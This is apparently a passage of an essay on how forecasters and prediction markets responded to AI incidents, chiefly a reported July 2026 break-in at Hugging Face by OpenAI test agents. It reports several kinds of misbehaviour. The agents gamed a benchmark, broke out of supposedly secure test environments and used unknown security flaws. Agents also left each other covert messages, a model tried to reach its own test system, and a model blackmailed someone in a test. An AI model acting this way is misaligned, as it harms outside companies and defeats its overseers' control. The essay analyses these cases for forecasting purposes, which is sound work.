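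Forecasters also have good reason not to change a forecast when the harm is small. The Manifold accident market counts each death as $10 million of damage, so one suicide is 1% of the $1 billion threshold. Deaths from separate incidents can't be added together, because the question is about a single event. The market's creator would count a disaster that a person told an AI to cause, provided the AI did the detailed planning. An attack like the one Anthropic reported in November could therefore qualify if it did enough damage.

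Small incidents may still be evidence about large ones. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* argues that plagues, wars and financial crises follow a power law, so the frequency of small disasters helps to predict that of large ones. If that holds for AI, a forecaster who expected ten minor incidents in a year and saw twelve would raise the estimated frequency by a fifth at most, and a 5% catastrophe forecast would become roughly 6%. The argument doesn't work for the blackmail test, which hurt nobody and mattered because of what it suggested about how a more capable model might behave.

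Forecasters may also expect incidents to make governments act. Three members of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 panel lowered their risk estimates for a similar reason after GPT-4. But the 22 forecasters on Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) put the chance of an insufficient policy response at 69%. An insufficient response could still help somewhat, but a forecaster who holds this view shouldn't be much reassured by the reaction to a chatbot's antisemitic posts.

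Each explanation implies a different pattern in other forecasts. If traders expected the incident, prices in earlier markets on that kind of event should have been high. If they thought it was too small to matter, prices for accidents with low death tolls should rise while those for extinction stay the same. If they were counting on governments to respond, the forecast probability of new AI laws should rise.

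If nobody was paying attention, these forecasts would not move and hardly anyone would trade. The Manifold accident market fits that description quite well in the spring and summer of 2025. The people who traded its 102 mana may have thought hard about Claude and Grok and left the price where it was, but inattention is enough to explain the result. Inattention is common on larger sites too. According to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), sport makes up roughly 90% of the trading on Kalshi, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% on Polymarket.

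Opinions about AI catastrophe are also unstable among people who do pay attention. Another member of Samotsvety's 2024 group wrote of moving back and forth between 0.2% and 20%, and joked about polling themselves and taking the geometric mean, 2%. That swing is 4.8 in log-odds, nearly seven times the rise from 25% to 40% on the 1,000-death question. If an incident shifted this forecaster's opinion by half a point, the shift would be impossible to detect.

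### The Hugging Face break-in

A much larger incident came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark and used at least three previously unknown security flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation* reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have hacked into companies from test environments that were supposed to be secure.

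This is close to what the sceptics on the 2023 panel said would change their minds, because it happened outside a laboratory and nobody had told the agents to do it. The most relevant market is Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, on whether such an incident would cause over $100 million of damage in 2026.

| Date | Price | Expected from time alone |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2026 | 22% | |
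| 9 May 2026 | 25% | 20% |
| 26 June 2026 | 21% | 17% |
| 30 September 2026 | No reading | 11% |

The May price is from Manifold, where the market had gained three traders since April, and the June price is from AI Digest. Both are a few points higher than they would have been if only time had passed, so traders may have become slightly more worried before the break-in. No dated price from after the break-in has turned up, but if one does, it could be compared with the last column. If the price was still 21% at the end of September, traders thought the remaining three months were about twice as risky as an average three months before the break-in.

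The break-in alone wouldn't settle the market. The rules require more than $100 million in measurable damage directly attributable to the AI, and an alarming attack can do less than that.

Some forecasters made predictions about the incident itself. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"…* is about whether the agents took the weights of any OpenAI model, the files someone would need to run a copy elsewhere. By 9 September the forecast was 7%, but only 14 people had contributed. Because the question is about what happened in July, the 7% doesn't show whether anyone became more worried about the future.

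We can compare AI timelines from before and after the incident. On 20 June, the median Metaculus date for weakly general AI, a less demanding milestone than general AI, was 23 June 2028. By 26 July it was two months later, 23 August 2028. The passage of time could account for about five weeks of that shift. The rest is small, and we'd expect the date to have moved earlier if the agents' skill had surprised people. However, OpenAI had explained the attack only five days before the second reading, and Metaculus members often take longer than that to update.

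Epoch AI argues that the skill shouldn't have surprised anyone, given earlier test results. Before the attack, the UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, could consistently take over a simulated company network, which would have taken human experts several working days. The testing firm Irregular had also seen the model discover previously unknown flaws in widely used software. A forecaster who knew these results would have learned little from the attack about what AI could do.

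Epoch AI is arguing about the models' ability, however, and treats their choice to attack as a separate and very important matter. That choice bears on the second factor, the chance of catastrophe given advanced AI. There had been a warning of this too, in an earlier test by the UK institute, when a model that was mistakenly given an impossible task tried to get into the system running the test. On AI Digest's June list, forecasters also gave a 70% chance that a consumer AI would hack something to answer a user's question, apparently by the end of 2027. So some people expected AI to break rules to complete a task, but they probably didn't expect it to attack another company.

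The policy response gave forecasters a reason to lower their forecasts and, a few weeks later, a reason to raise them. The Center for AI Safety reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to understand the attacks and prevent more. In August, however, OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

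An event study would also have trouble choosing a date, because the news came out over several weeks. On 5 August, OpenAI researchers told a security conference that agents in separate tests had been leaving each other messages since May. OpenAI's two technical reports didn't appear until late August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, called them the big news of the week.

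The wider public seems to have noticed extinction risk later still. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in the second week of September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views. A study that measured forecasts for 15 trading days after OpenAI's admission would have ended on 11 August, four weeks before the panic.
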